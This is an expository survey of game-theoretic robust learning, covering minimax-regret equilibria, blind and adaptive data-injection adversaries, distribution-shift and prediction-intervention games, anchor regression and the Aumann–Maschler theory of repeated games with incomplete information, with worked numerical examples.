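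*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) varies the level of uncertainty from zero, where the players know the payoffs, to a maximum of one. It measures the effect of uncertainty on a player by the extra profit the player forgoes, called the opportunity cost of uncertainty. In the Gaussian game with k = 2 and ‖θ‖ = 2, the adversary's opportunity cost is 10.8 percentage points, because the error would rise by that much if the adversary learned θ and the learner kept w along θ. The robust equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the fully informed game only to within 10.8 points, which is a poor approximation when the error itself is 5.1 per cent.

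### Minimax-regret equilibria

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* builds an equilibrium on regret. Its main example is a game of capture the flag in which a Blue team searches for a flag and only the Red team knows where it is. Blue corresponds to the adversary here, since it lacks the information, and Red to the learner. Let V(r, b; θ) be Blue's expected payoff when Red follows the rule r, Blue plays b and the hidden fact is θ. Blue's regret is

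R(r, b; θ) = max over b′ of V(r, b′; θ) − V(r, b; θ).

In a minimax-regret equilibrium, b minimises the largest regret over all θ given Red's rule r, and r is a best reply to b for each θ.

This benchmark holds the learner's strategy fixed, whereas v(θ) above lets the learner adapt to an informed adversary. Both give the same regret in the Gaussian game, because the learner sets w along θ in either case, but they differ in the original feature game. With n = 2, the learner always uses its stronger feature and has an accuracy of 0.70. An adversary who found out which feature that is could cut accuracy to 0.5, a regret of 20 points. But a learner who knew that the adversary had found out would start to mix and keep an accuracy of 0.671, a regret of 2.9 points. The information is therefore worth 20 points to the adversary if it can acquire it secretly and 2.9 points if it cannot.

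A low worst-case regret gives a guarantee for every distribution μ over θ, including one chosen by an opponent who wants to exploit Blue's expectations. Blue's average payoff is at least

the mean over μ of [max over b′ of V(r, b′; θ)] − max over θ of R(r, b; θ).

The first term is what Blue would get if it knew θ. The minimax-regret strategy minimizes the second term, so for a fixed r it gives the highest such bound for all distributions at once.

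Ignoring probabilities can make Blue too cautious, because a very unlikely θ counts as much as a likely one. The paper therefore proposes a compromise, the probabilistically robust minimax-regret equilibrium. Blue starts from a rough prior and a threshold t, and considers every distribution in which any set of θ values with prior probability at most t still has probability at most t. Blue then minimises its largest average regret over these distributions.

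For example, suppose the prior over five possibilities is (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.03, 0.12) and t = 0.12. The last two probabilities must each stay at or below 0.12, but the third, only slightly larger than the fifth, can rise from 0.15 to 1. Results may therefore be sensitive to the choice of t. An adversary who knows only a subspace has no rough prior, so it would have to use the version without probabilities.

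Both kinds of equilibrium exist if θ has finitely many possible values, the strategy sets are compact and convex, and V is continuous, concave in Blue's strategy and convex in Red's. This result covers a finite list of directions for θ but not a sphere of them. Computing an equilibrium is hard because regret compares Blue's strategy with a different optimum for each θ. The paper solves a relaxed problem and measures how far the solution is from a true equilibrium.

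A numerical example in the paper compares the criteria using three types with prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. Three of Blue's five actions each suit one type, and the other two are compromises. Red has only one action, so the example tests decision rules rather than strategic play.

| Blue's criterion | Blue's choice |
|---|---|
| Average payoff under the prior | Always the action suited to the second type |
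| Worst-case regret over all types | 39% on the first type's action, 39% on the third's, 22% on one compromise |
| Worst-case regret if the third type's probability is at most 0.15 | 46% on the first type's action, 54% on the other compromise |
| Worst-case payoff under the same limit | 8% on the first type's action, 92% on the other compromise |

Within that limit, the compromise rule in the third row had the lowest worst-case regret and the highest average payoff (0.735, versus 0.696 for the rule in the fourth row). Its worst-case payoff was lower than the fourth-row rule's (0.435 versus 0.627). Blue therefore has to decide which of these measures it cares about, as in the feature example above.

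For larger games, *Beyond Bayesian Nash* trains a growing population of strategies by reinforcement learning. In capture-the-flag games on graphs, the resulting strategies did substantially better across the worst flag locations than strategies based on a prior.

### Attackers who add data without seeing any

So far the learner has known θ. In *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners*, Beatson, Wang and Liu (2016) studied a learner who must estimate θ and an adversary who adds false examples to the training data. The adversary knows only the family {F_θ} of possible distributions, not θ itself, and does not see the training data. It might be an intruder trying to mislead a network monitor, or a person who feeds invented activity to an online service to stop it from inferring their income or medical history.

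Each example is genuine with probability α and false otherwise, so the data follow the mixture

αF_θ + (1 − α)G,

where G is the distribution the adversary chose. The learner knows α. Beatson and colleagues measure its performance by the minimax risk, the smallest squared error that an estimator can guarantee for every θ. They consider an informed learner, who knows G, and a blind learner, who knows only a family to which G belongs.

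Against an informed learner, the adversary spreads its false examples uniformly over the data space, which must be bounded. Beatson and colleagues derive a lower bound on the risk under this attack. In a standard linear regression with d coefficients, noise of size at most s and suitably scaled inputs, the risk is at least of order

s²d(1 − α)/(α²n),

compared with s²d/n when all n examples are genuine. The attack thus shrinks the effective sample size by a factor of at least (1 − α)/α². If three quarters of the examples are false, this factor is 12. A learner with 12,000 examples, of which 3,000 are genuine, then has an effective sample of at most 1,000. With half of the examples false, the bound is no stronger than the obvious one from losing the false half, and with fewer it is weaker.

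For estimating the mean of a distribution, Beatson and colleagues state a much stronger bound, of order √((1 − α)/(α²n)). This bound cannot hold for large n if the data lie in a fixed interval, because the informed learner can average all the examples, subtract the known contribution of G and divide by α. Its squared error is then at most of order 1/(α²n), which falls below the stated bound as n grows. This method works for any α above zero, so a blind adversary can slow an informed learner's convergence but not prevent it.

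A blind learner cannot subtract G, and the adversary can prevent learning altogether if at least half of the examples are false. For any two candidates F₁ and F₂, there are then false distributions G₁ and G₂ that make the two mixtures identical, so no amount of data can distinguish F₁ from F₂. For example, when exactly half of the examples are false, data from F₁ with false examples from F₂ look the same as data from F₂ with false examples from F₁.

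With fewer false examples, the adversary can still imitate the genuine data by drawing G from the same family. The two mixtures now differ by (2α − 1)(F₁ − F₂), which is small when α is near one half. Beatson and colleagues find that this mimic attack limits the effective sample size to n(2α − 1)²/(1 − α). When 40 per cent of the examples are false, this limit is a tenth of n.

The formula in *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016) gives only an upper limit on the effective sample size, so a value above n is uninformative. One NIPS reviewer objected that with 10 per cent of the examples false, the formula gives 6.4n, as if false data helped the learner. The published paper claims an effect only when more than a quarter of the examples are false. The bounds may be loose even in that range, and the paper has no experiments.

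### Adversaries who see the sample but not the distribution

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that an adversary who sees the data but doesn't know the distribution it came from can make learning impossible. A sample is drawn from an unknown distribution p in a known class. An adaptive adversary inspects the sample and adds or deletes a fixed share η of points before the learner sees it. The learner then has to produce an estimate close to p in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

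A class is robustly learnable if, with enough data, the learner can reduce its error to a fixed multiple of η plus an arbitrarily small amount. A class from earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues is learnable without an adversary, but Lechner and colleagues proved that it is not robustly learnable against an adaptive adversary, whether the adversary adds points or deletes them.

The result is more surprising given the same earlier work, in which Ben-David and colleagues showed that every learnable class stays robustly learnable against an oblivious adversary who can only add points. That adversary knows the learner's algorithm and p, the distribution the sample comes from, but must choose a distribution of false points before nature draws the sample. The adaptive adversary in the new proof sees the sample and makes no use of p, so seeing the sample can help an adversary more than knowing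 p.

The proof uses a distribution p in the class and a collection of alternatives that all differ substantially from p. If the adversary can alter samples so that the learner cannot reliably tell p from a randomly drawn alternative, the learner must fail on at least one of these distributions. An adversary who deletes points can do this by removing the points that would reveal the alternative. Lechner and colleagues convert this into an attack that adds points, in which the adversary inserts the points that the deleting adversary would have removed from a sample of a different distribution. For the class in their theorem, a single adversary of either kind defeats every learner without knowing the learner's algorithm.

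The theorem shows only that a hard class exists. It concerns estimating whole distributions, with no limit on how many values the data can take, and Lechner and colleagues call their own problem "somewhat contrived". For distributions on a finite set, they cite a general method that protects a learner from adaptive adversaries by collecting a larger dataset and using a random part of it. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values. They also cite work on testing the mean of a Gaussian, where an adaptive adversary forces the learner to collect more data but does not make the task impossible.

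### Why ignorance protects the learner only in the Gaussian game

In the Gaussian game, the learner has information that the adversary lacks, and whether a shift helps or harms the learner depends on the direction of θ. In the data-injection results, neither player knows θ, and the learner sees only data that the adversary has tampered with. The adversary can succeed without finding θ by making different values of θ look alike, and an attack that makes F₁ look like F₂ also makes F₂ look like F₁.

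In the Gaussian game on a line, let θ be 2 or −2 with equal probability, and let σ = 1. If the learner knows the sign of θ and the adversary does not, a shift of length 1 produces an error of 8.0 per cent. For comparison, suppose instead that the learner has to find the sign from a very large set of labelled examples, half of them false, and then classifies new, unshifted inputs.

| Who adds the false examples | Learner's error on new inputs |
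|---|---|
| An adversary who knows θ and draws false examples from the opposite sign | 50% |
| A blind adversary who picks a sign at random and draws false examples from it | 26.1% |
| An adaptive adversary who copies each genuine example and reverses its label | 50% |

The blind adversary picks the true sign half of the time, and its false examples are then as good as genuine ones. Otherwise the data are an even mixture of both signs and the learner has to guess, so overall it gets the sign wrong a quarter of the time. The adversary's ignorance therefore cuts the learner's average error by about half. The minimax risk that Beatson and colleagues study instead covers the worst combination of θ and G, including the case where a blind adversary happens to pick the false sign, so the learner's worst-case error in choosing between two candidates is one half whether or not the adversary knows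 θ. The Gaussian learner also gained nothing from the adversary's ignorance when its guarantee had to hold for every θ and every shift.

The adaptive adversary knows nothing about θ in advance, but it can produce the right false data by reversing the labels in its sample. Reversing the labels of examples drawn with θ = 2 gives examples distributed as if θ were −2, and vice versa, so the adversary does not need to know the sign. The adversaries of Lechner and colleagues also work from the sample, though their theorem is harder to prove because these adversaries must defeat the learner with a much smaller share of false data.

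A single labelled example that the learner knew to be genuine would restore much of its advantage. The learner could then identify the sign with a probability of 97.7 per cent, and its error on new inputs would fall from 50 to 4.4 per cent, whatever the adversary had done to the rest of the data.

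## Distribution-shift games and what the adversary must know to play them

In a distribution-shift game, the adversary chooses the test distribution from a permitted set. The usual case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation of labels to inputs stays fixed. The Gaussian game is different because a shifted input keeps its label, so a positive input that moves from θ to −θ is still positive. Under covariate shift, it would get a new label, drawn by the rule at −θ.

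A learner who knows this rule can use the same predictor for every distribution of inputs. The adversary can choose inputs whose labels are hard to predict, but no other predictor would do better on them. The adversary can therefore use covariate shift to exploit a learner only if the learner does not know the rule or cannot express it. So in most of the games below, the learner is the one who lacks information. The worked examples in this section, and the results for adversaries with restricted knowledge, come directly from the definitions, not from a published paper.

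### Maximum entropy as a game

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, analysed a game between a decision maker (the learner) and Nature (the adversary). Nature picks a distribution P from a set Γ. The learner, who knows Γ but not P, announces a forecast q that assigns a probability to each outcome. If the outcome is x, the learner loses −log q(x), the log loss.

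If the learner knew P, its best forecast would be P itself, and its expected loss would be the entropy of P,

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Nature would then do the most damage by choosing the distribution in Γ with the highest entropy. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under very general conditions, when Γ is closed and convex, this distribution is also the minimax forecast for a learner who does not know P. They trace the result back at least to Topsøe in 1979.

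The most common application is a set Γ defined by linear constraints, such as a known mean. Suppose the outcome is 0, 1 or 2 and the learner knows only that its mean is 4/7. The possible distributions are

(3/7 + s, 4/7 − 2s, s), with s between 0 and 2/7.

Entropy is highest at s = 1/7, which gives the forecast (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). With logarithms to base 2, the learner loses 0.81 bits if the outcome is 0, 1.81 if it is 1 and 2.81 if it is 2. The loss is 0.81 plus the outcome, so every distribution with mean 4/7 gives an expected loss of 0.81 + 4/7, or 1.38 bits, and Nature cannot raise it. The learner cannot guarantee a lower expected loss, because Nature may choose s = 1/7, and every other forecast then does worse. For example, the forecast (1/2, 3/7, 1/14) has an expected loss of only 1.13 bits if s = 0, but 1.80 if s = 2/7.

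The probabilities in this example form a vector p. The learner knows the inner product of p with (1, 1, 1), because probabilities add up to 1, and with (0, 1, 2), because it knows the mean. It therefore knows the projection of p onto the plane that these two vectors span, but not the component of p along (1, −2, 1), which Nature controls through s. Nature chooses p, so it needs to know only the constraint and the loss function to play optimally.

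A different loss changes both strategies. Suppose the learner guesses the outcome and loses 1 for a wrong guess. The best fixed guess is 0, which has a worst-case error of 4/7, or 57.1 per cent. Guessing 0 two thirds of the time and 1 otherwise lowers the worst-case error to 11/21, or 52.4 per cent, and the error is the same for every distribution in Γ. Nature's hardest distribution is now (10/21, 10/21, 1/21), which makes 0 and 1 equally likely. Grünwald and Dawid extend the idea of entropy to such losses and note that randomised choices can matter for them. They take no position on whether people should use minimax or maximum-entropy methods, both of which have known problems.

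### Reweighting the training data

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, applied this approach to covariate shift. Their adversary cannot create new inputs. It multiplies the weight of each training example by

w(x) = α₁k₁(x) + … + α_J k_J(x),

where the functions k_j are fixed in advance and might, for example, indicate age groups. The weights must average 1, and each α_j must lie between 0 and a bound B. The learner picks the model with the lowest worst-case weighted loss.

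The learner needs to prepare for such shifts only if its models are too simple. Wen and colleagues call a model a dominant strategy if it does at least as well as every other available model under every permitted weighting. They proved that if a dominant strategy exists, ordinary unweighted training finds one, provided that the adversary's set allows small departures from equal weights in every permitted direction. So if the ordinary model has a higher worst-case loss than the minimax model, no dominant strategy exists and correcting for the shift may help. If the two losses are equal, a dominant strategy probably exists.

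For example, suppose two groups are the same size in the training data. The outcome has mean 0 and variance 1 in the first group, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The adversary can change the second group's share to anything between 25 and 75 per cent, and the loss is the squared error. A learner who can make a separate prediction for each group chooses 0 and 2 whatever the shares are. A learner who must predict the same number for everyone would choose 1 after ordinary training, and the adversary could then raise its loss from 3 to 3.5 by increasing the second group's share to 75 per cent. The minimax prediction is 1.5, which has a loss of 3.25 whatever the shares are.

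An adversary who knows only the projection of the vector of losses onto the span of the functions k_j does as well as one who knows the loss on every example. This is because the total weighted loss is the sum of α_j c_j, where c_j is the average over the examples of k_j(x) times the loss, and these J averages depend only on the projection. In the example with two groups, the adversary needs to know only which group has the higher loss. If it had to guess, it would be as likely to lower the learner's loss from 3 to 2.5 as to raise it to 3.5, so its expected gain would be zero.

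In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) studied a much freer adversary. It can weight each input-label pair separately, so it can also change how labels relate to inputs. It is limited only by a bound on the f-divergence, which measures how far the weights stray from 1. Hu and colleagues proved that for the error rate, a classifier with a lower ordinary error also has a lower worst-case error, as long as the worst-case error is below 1. A learner who minimises the worst-case error therefore ends up with the classifier that best fits the training distribution, just as it would if it ignored the adversary.

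The reason is that every mistake costs the same. The adversary does best to give all misclassified examples one high weight and all the others one low weight, so only the total share of mistakes matters. Suppose the average squared difference between the weights and 1 can be at most 1/4. A classifier with an ordinary error of e then has a worst-case error of

e + ½√(e(1 − e))

for e up to 0.8. An error of 10 per cent becomes 25 per cent, and an error of 20 per cent becomes 40 per cent, whichever inputs the classifier gets wrong.

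Learners usually train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues proved that when the prediction is a single number, a solution to the minimax problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its error rate more robust. They recommend shrinking the permitted set by making assumptions about the structure of the shift, as Wen and colleagues do with their fixed functions k_j.

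Preparing a learner for altered inputs doesn't necessarily prepare it for a shifted distribution. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a Gaussian model in which one feature always reflects the label and another usually does. They trained a classifier on inputs that an attack had altered, then tested it on data where the second feature was no longer informative. Training on attacks that limit the change in each coordinate made the classifier more robust to this shift when the second feature's correlation with the label was moderate. When the correlation was strong, it helped only if the first feature was easier to learn than the second.

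### When the training inputs span only a subspace

In *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (Liang, 2022), the learner has the kind of partial knowledge that the adversary had in earlier sections. The training inputs all lie in a subspace V. As before, θ = a + b, where a is the projection of θ onto V and b is the rest. Like the loan applicants of Bechavod and colleagues, the learner can find out a but nothing about b, and it uses a as its model.

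The adversary knows θ and moves the inputs to raise the learner's expected loss. Each input x follows

x_{t+1} = x_t + γ∇L(x_t),

where L(x) is the expected loss of the learner's model at x, ∇L is its gradient and γ is the step size. The learner keeps its model fixed during these steps and retrains afterwards.

In regression, the outcome at x is normal with mean ⟨x, θ⟩ and variance 1, and the loss is the squared error. The expected loss is then L(x) = 1 + ⟨x, b⟩², which gives the update

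x_{t+1} = x_t + 2γ⟨x_t, b⟩b.

Each step multiplies the component of x along b by 1 + 2γ‖b‖² and leaves the rest unchanged. In the earlier example, ‖a‖ = 1.6 and ‖b‖ = 1.2, so we can choose axes in which θ = (1.6, 1.2) and a = (1.6, 0). With γ = 0.1, an input that starts at (1, 0.01) reaches about (1, 249) after 40 steps, less than a quarter of a degree from the direction of b.

The starting component of 0.01 is essential because Liang proves convergence only for inputs with a non-zero component along the part of θ that the learner is missing. If the inputs are exactly in V and the learner has learned a exactly, this component and the gradient are both zero. The component can be non-zero if the learner's estimate of a is slightly wrong, as it would be with a finite sample.

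In classification, the label at x is 1 with probability S(⟨x, θ⟩) and 0 otherwise, where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the loss is the logistic loss. Writing S′ for the derivative of S, the update is

x_{t+1} = x_t + γ[−S′(⟨x_t, θ⟩)⟨x_t, a⟩θ + (S(⟨x_t, a⟩) − S(⟨x_t, θ⟩))a].

The learner's prediction is accurate for an input in V, so the second term is zero there. If the learner predicts label 1, the first term moves the input along −θ, which makes the label less certain and takes the input partly out of V. Outside V, the learner overestimates the probability of label 1. The second term then pushes the input along a, which raises the learner's estimate further.

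These two forces turn the input towards a direction perpendicular to θ. In the example, this direction is (0.6, −0.8). When the input is five times this vector, the learner gives label 1 a probability of 99.2 per cent, but the true probability is 50 per cent.

The table summarises Liang's results for the two cases. The classification result also requires a small step size and a trajectory that reaches a suitable starting region.

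| | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that the inputs approach | b or −b | ‖b‖²a − ‖a‖²b or its negative |
| Shortfall of the cosine from 1 after T steps | of order e^(−cT), with c = 2 log(1 + 2γ‖b‖²) | of order (log T)²/T² |
| Effect of retraining on the shifted inputs | one gradient step recovers θ | no progress towards θ along its own direction |

Liang calls the regression result a blessing and the classification result a curse. In regression, the adversary's most damaging inputs are also the most informative about b. In classification, they lie where both labels are equally likely, and they give the learner no information about θ. The retraining results hold in the limit of a long shift followed by a large sample.

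The coin tosses depend on rescaling every shifted input to length 1 before the learner retrains, a step that Liang treats as a convenience. Without rescaling, ⟨x, θ⟩ slowly goes to minus infinity for the inputs described above, even though the angle between x and θ approaches 90°. The labels of these inputs then become almost certain to be 0, while the learner still predicts 1.

Liang simulated both cases in 200 dimensions, with inputs from a random 100-dimensional subspace and θ = (1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/200). The regression inputs had lined up with the missing part of θ by step 40, while the classification inputs took about 175 steps to come close to the predicted direction. The regression inputs must have started with at least a trace of the missing direction, perhaps from rounding error, or they could not have moved.

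### An adversary who knows only the same projection

Liang's adversary uses b at every step. If it instead knows a but not b, and treats the hidden part as zero, as the learner does, its updates are the same as above with a in place of θ.

Under squared loss, this adversary believes that the learner's model is already correct. It calculates an expected loss of 1 at every input, inside or outside V, so its gradient is zero everywhere and it cannot move. Liang observes that a learner who has found θ is safe from the fully informed adversary for the same reason. The informed adversary also has a zero gradient at inputs exactly in V, but even a tiny displacement along b makes the gradient nonzero, and the adversary can then amplify that displacement.

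Under logistic loss, the restricted adversary still moves. With a in place of θ, the second term of the update disappears and leaves

x_{t+1} = x_t − γS′(⟨x_t, a⟩)⟨x_t, a⟩a.

This pushes every input towards the learner's decision boundary, where ⟨x, a⟩ = 0, and keeps it in V. If γ‖a‖² is below 4, no input crosses the boundary. In the example with a = (1.6, 0) and γ = 0.1, an input moves from (1, 0) to about (0.10, 0) in 40 steps, and the learner's error on it rises from 16.8 to 45.8 per cent.

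These calculations are correct even though the adversary does not know b, because ⟨x, θ⟩ = ⟨x, a⟩ for every x in V. The expected logistic loss on inputs in V is the entropy of the label, which is highest at the boundary, where both labels are equally likely. A learner who knew θ would make just as many errors on these inputs. The restricted adversary can therefore make the task harder but cannot exploit what the learner does not know. The informed adversary can exploit it by moving inputs to places where the learner is confident but a learner who knew θ would not be.

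Retraining does not help the learner find b in either restricted case, because the inputs stay in V. In regression, this means the informed adversary causes a much larger loss at first but also lets the learner find b, while the restricted adversary does neither.

Treating the hidden part as zero is stronger than merely not knowing it. Suppose the adversary knows that b has length s and considers all directions in the m-dimensional hidden space equally likely. For an input whose component outside V is h, the expected squared loss is now

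1 + s²‖h‖²/m.

The adversary still cannot move an input exactly in V by following the gradient, but once an input is outside V, the adversary pushes it further along h. Each step multiplies the length of h by 1 + 2γs²/m, compared with 1 + 2γs² for the informed adversary pushing along b. With s = 1.2 and m = 10, a displacement of length 1 in a random hidden direction adds 0.144 to the loss on average, a tenth of the 1.44 that the same displacement along b adds.

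In the Gaussian game, a wrong guess can help the learner because opposite shifts have opposite effects. Under squared loss, the extra loss is ⟨x, b⟩², which is the same for opposite displacements. The adversary therefore doesn't need to know the sign of b, and no displacement out of V helps the learner.

### Shifts confined to a known subspace

The adversary may instead know everything but only be able to shift the distribution within a subspace. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, showed how a learner can prepare for such shifts using ordinary regression data. Their method minimises the loss under the worst permitted shift, which is the learner's problem when the adversary moves last, although they do not model a strategic opponent.

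The method uses an anchor A, an observed variable that influences the others without being influenced by them, such as the laboratory or year the data came from. The predictors X, the outcome Y and any hidden variables H satisfy a system of linear equations,

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA,

where B describes how the variables affect one another, ε is random noise and M describes how the anchor shifts them. A distribution shift replaces MA with another vector v from the span of the columns of M. The learner does not need to know B or M, because it can see how the data vary with A.

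For a regression coefficient vector β, let R = Y − ⟨X, β⟩ be the prediction error and P_A R the part of R that is a linear function of A. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γE[(P_A R)²] = the largest expected value of R² over the permitted shifts.

Here γ sets the size of the shifts and is not the step size. The permitted shifts are those v for which γM E[AAᵀ]Mᵀ − vvᵀ is positive semidefinite. This limits v to at most √γ times the typical shift the anchor causes in the training data. Anchor regression chooses β to minimise the left-hand side, so it also minimises the worst-case loss.

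In an example from the paper, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H and the noise terms are standard normal, and

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

A shift replaces A with a number t. Different choices of γ give several familiar methods. The coefficient is 1 + 2/(γ + 2). The table gives each method's mean squared error, computed from these equations.

| Method | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = √5 | t = 5 |
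|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the effect of A first (γ = 0) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Instrumental variables (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, anchor regression has the lowest worst-case error for shifts of up to √5. The instrumental-variables coefficient of 1 is the true causal effect of X on Y. Its error stays the same however large the shift in X, but it predicts better than anchor regression only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. Causal coefficients do not protect against shifts in hidden variables. In another of the paper's examples, where the shift acts on the hidden variable H, the direct causal effect predicts worse than the other three methods at every size of shift.

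An adversary would need very little information to carry out the worst shift. The mean squared error under a shift v is a constant plus ⟨u, v⟩², where u measures how strongly the learner's prediction error responds to a shift in each variable. Since v must lie in the span of M, only the projection of u onto that span matters. In the example the span is a line, so the adversary can produce the worst shift by using its full budget in either direction. If the span had q dimensions and the budget were the same in all of them, an adversary who knew nothing about u could pick a direction at random and cause, on average, 1/q of the extra loss that an informed adversary would.

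### Followers who see the predictor and choose an intervention

Anchor regression is designed for the worst shift, but people who respond to a predictor usually have their own aims. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. Drivers who want a lower premium can add safety features or choose a different colour, but only the safety features make a claim less likely.

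The game has a leader and a follower. The leader, who corresponds to the learner, commits to a prediction function f. The follower sees f and chooses an intervention e, which changes how some of the inputs arise but leaves the mechanism that produces the outcome Y alone. If R_e(f) is the leader's expected loss and V_e(f) the follower's payoff, the leader solves

min over f of max over e in E\*(f) of R_e(f),

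where E\*(f) contains the interventions that maximise V_e(f). The leader knows which inputs the follower can change, but may not know the follower's payoff.

How much the follower must know depends on its objective. Kühne and colleagues assume that it can evaluate its own payoff under every intervention. To maximise the leader's loss, it needs to know how Y behaves. If it only wants a low prediction, it can observe the inputs under each intervention and compute f, without learning anything about Y.

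The leader can protect itself by choosing an invariant set of inputs, meaning one for which the distribution of Y given the inputs is the same under every permitted intervention. The direct causes of Y form such a set. The stable blanket is a larger invariant set that also contains the direct effects of Y that the follower cannot influence, and the other direct causes of those effects. It excludes every direct effect of Y that the follower can manipulate, and everything downstream of those effects.

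Their theorem comparing the two sets covers followers who want to maximise the leader's loss and followers whose payoff is a linear function of the average prediction, minus a cost that does not depend on f. In both cases, after the follower responds, the best predictor based on the stable blanket has a loss no higher than that of the best predictor based on the direct causes. For other payoffs, the order can reverse.

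A leader who knows nothing about the follower's payoff can minimise its worst-case loss over all permitted interventions, which is an upper bound on its loss in the game. Kühne and colleagues proved that the stable-blanket predictor has the smallest worst-case loss, even among predictors that use every input, if the follower can intervene strongly enough to destroy any extra information about Y in the inputs this predictor leaves out. The learner in the Gaussian game used the same kind of defence when it ignored the only two coordinates the adversary could change.

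If the follower cannot destroy that information, leaving those inputs out can increase the predictor's error. In one of the paper's counterexamples, Y is a fair coin toss and the follower can manipulate an input X₂ that depends on Y. Another input, X₁, always equals Y when X₂ is 0 and equals Y with probability 1 − p when X₂ is 1. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always gives a probability of 1/2 and has a mean squared error of 0.25. Whatever the follower does, a predictor that uses both inputs has an error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.1.

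Kühne and colleagues also tested the game on a physical device in which sensors measure light from an adjustable source. The leader used the light settings and the other sensors' readings to predict a label based on one sensor. The follower tried to keep the average prediction low and could interfere with two of the sensors. It chose among up to 49 interventions after seeing 500 observations of the inputs under each, but no labels.

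The follower could lower the average prediction much only against the predictor that used every input, and this predictor had the highest error when the follower had a wide choice of interventions. A predictor that used only the light settings was harder to manipulate but less accurate than one that also used the two sensors the follower could not reach. The causal graph inferred from the device's documentation suggested that the light settings were enough, but some of the independences it implied did not hold in the data. A method that searched for invariant sets in data from three training environments, without using the graph, chose the more accurate set, which included the two sensors.

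## How repeated play reveals what the adversary did not know

A learner who acts on its knowledge of θ reveals some of that knowledge to the adversary. In the feature game with n = 2, a learner who relies on its stronger feature has an accuracy of 0.70 in the first round. Once the adversary has seen which feature that is, it can limit the learner's accuracy to 0.671. The calculations for the feature and Gaussian games in this section, and the worked example with applicants at the end, come directly from the definitions, not from a published paper.

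Randomising alone does not stop the learner from revealing which feature is stronger. Suppose the learner uses the full-knowledge mixture from the start, relying on the stronger feature with probability 3/7. Over 100 rounds it uses that feature about 43 times and the weaker one about 57 times. An adversary who guesses that the less used feature is the stronger one will be right about 92 per cent of the time. To reveal nothing, the learner has to use the same probabilities whichever feature is stronger, which means making no use of its information.

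### The Aumann–Maschler theorem

The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how an informed player should make this trade-off, in work that *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* dates to 1966–68. Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out their model and a proof. A state is drawn from a finite set according to a prior p, and only the informed player, here the learner, is told what it is. The two players then play the same zero-sum game repeatedly, with the state fixed. After each round both players see the two actions, but the adversary need not see the payoff. Each player cares about its average payoff over a long run of rounds.

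Let u(p) be the value of the game in which the learner ignores its information. Both players then face the average of the possible games, weighted by p. The learner can earn u(p) in every round, because actions that do not depend on the state reveal nothing. It can sometimes earn more by revealing information first. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u.

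A concave function appears because the learner controls what the adversary comes to believe. If the learner's first action depends on the state, the adversary sees action s with some probability λₛ and updates its belief from p to pₛ. These new beliefs, weighted by λₛ, always average to p. The learner can produce any set of beliefs with that average by choosing action s in state k with probability λₛpₛ(k)/p(k). If the learner ignores its information from then on, it earns u(pₛ) in each later round. Its average payoff is the sum of λₛu(pₛ), and the highest such sum is cav u(p).

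The learner cannot do better in the long run, because beliefs cannot keep moving. In any round, its gain over the non-revealing game is at most proportional to how far its action shifts the adversary's belief. The squared changes in the probability of state k add up to at most p(k)(1 − p(k)) on average. Over T rounds, the average shift per round is therefore at most of order 1/√T. Renault derives the bound

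value of the T-round game ≤ cav u(p) + M Σ √(p(k)(1 − p(k)))/√T,

where M is the largest payoff in absolute value and the sum runs over the states.

The informed player's best strategy may reveal part of what it knows. In one of Renault's examples, two states are equally likely, and the informed player earns 0 in the long run whether it reveals everything or nothing. It can earn 1 by choosing one of two actions at random and repeating it forever. It picks the first action with probability 3/4 in the first state and 1/4 in the second, so its opponent's belief in the first state moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there.

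### The repeated feature game

Take the feature game with n = 2, and let p be the probability that feature 1 is the stronger one. To a learner who ignores its information, feature 1 has an average accuracy of 0.8 + 0.1p and feature 2 an average accuracy of 0.9 − 0.1p. They beat a coin toss by a = 0.3 + 0.1p and b = 0.4 − 0.1p, which add up to 0.7. The formula 1/2 + ab/(a + b) from the game with full knowledge then gives

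u(p) = 1/2 + (0.3 + 0.1p)(0.4 − 0.1p)/0.7 = (0.47 + 0.01p(1 − p))/0.7.

This function is concave, so cav u = u and the learner should reveal nothing. At p = 1/2, the learner chooses between the features by a fair coin toss in every round, and its long-run accuracy is 0.675. Its accuracy would fall to 0.674 if it let the adversary's belief move to 1/4 or 3/4, and to 0.671 if it revealed everything.

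The adversary's ignorance of the true parameters raises accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in a single round but by only 0.36 points in the long run.

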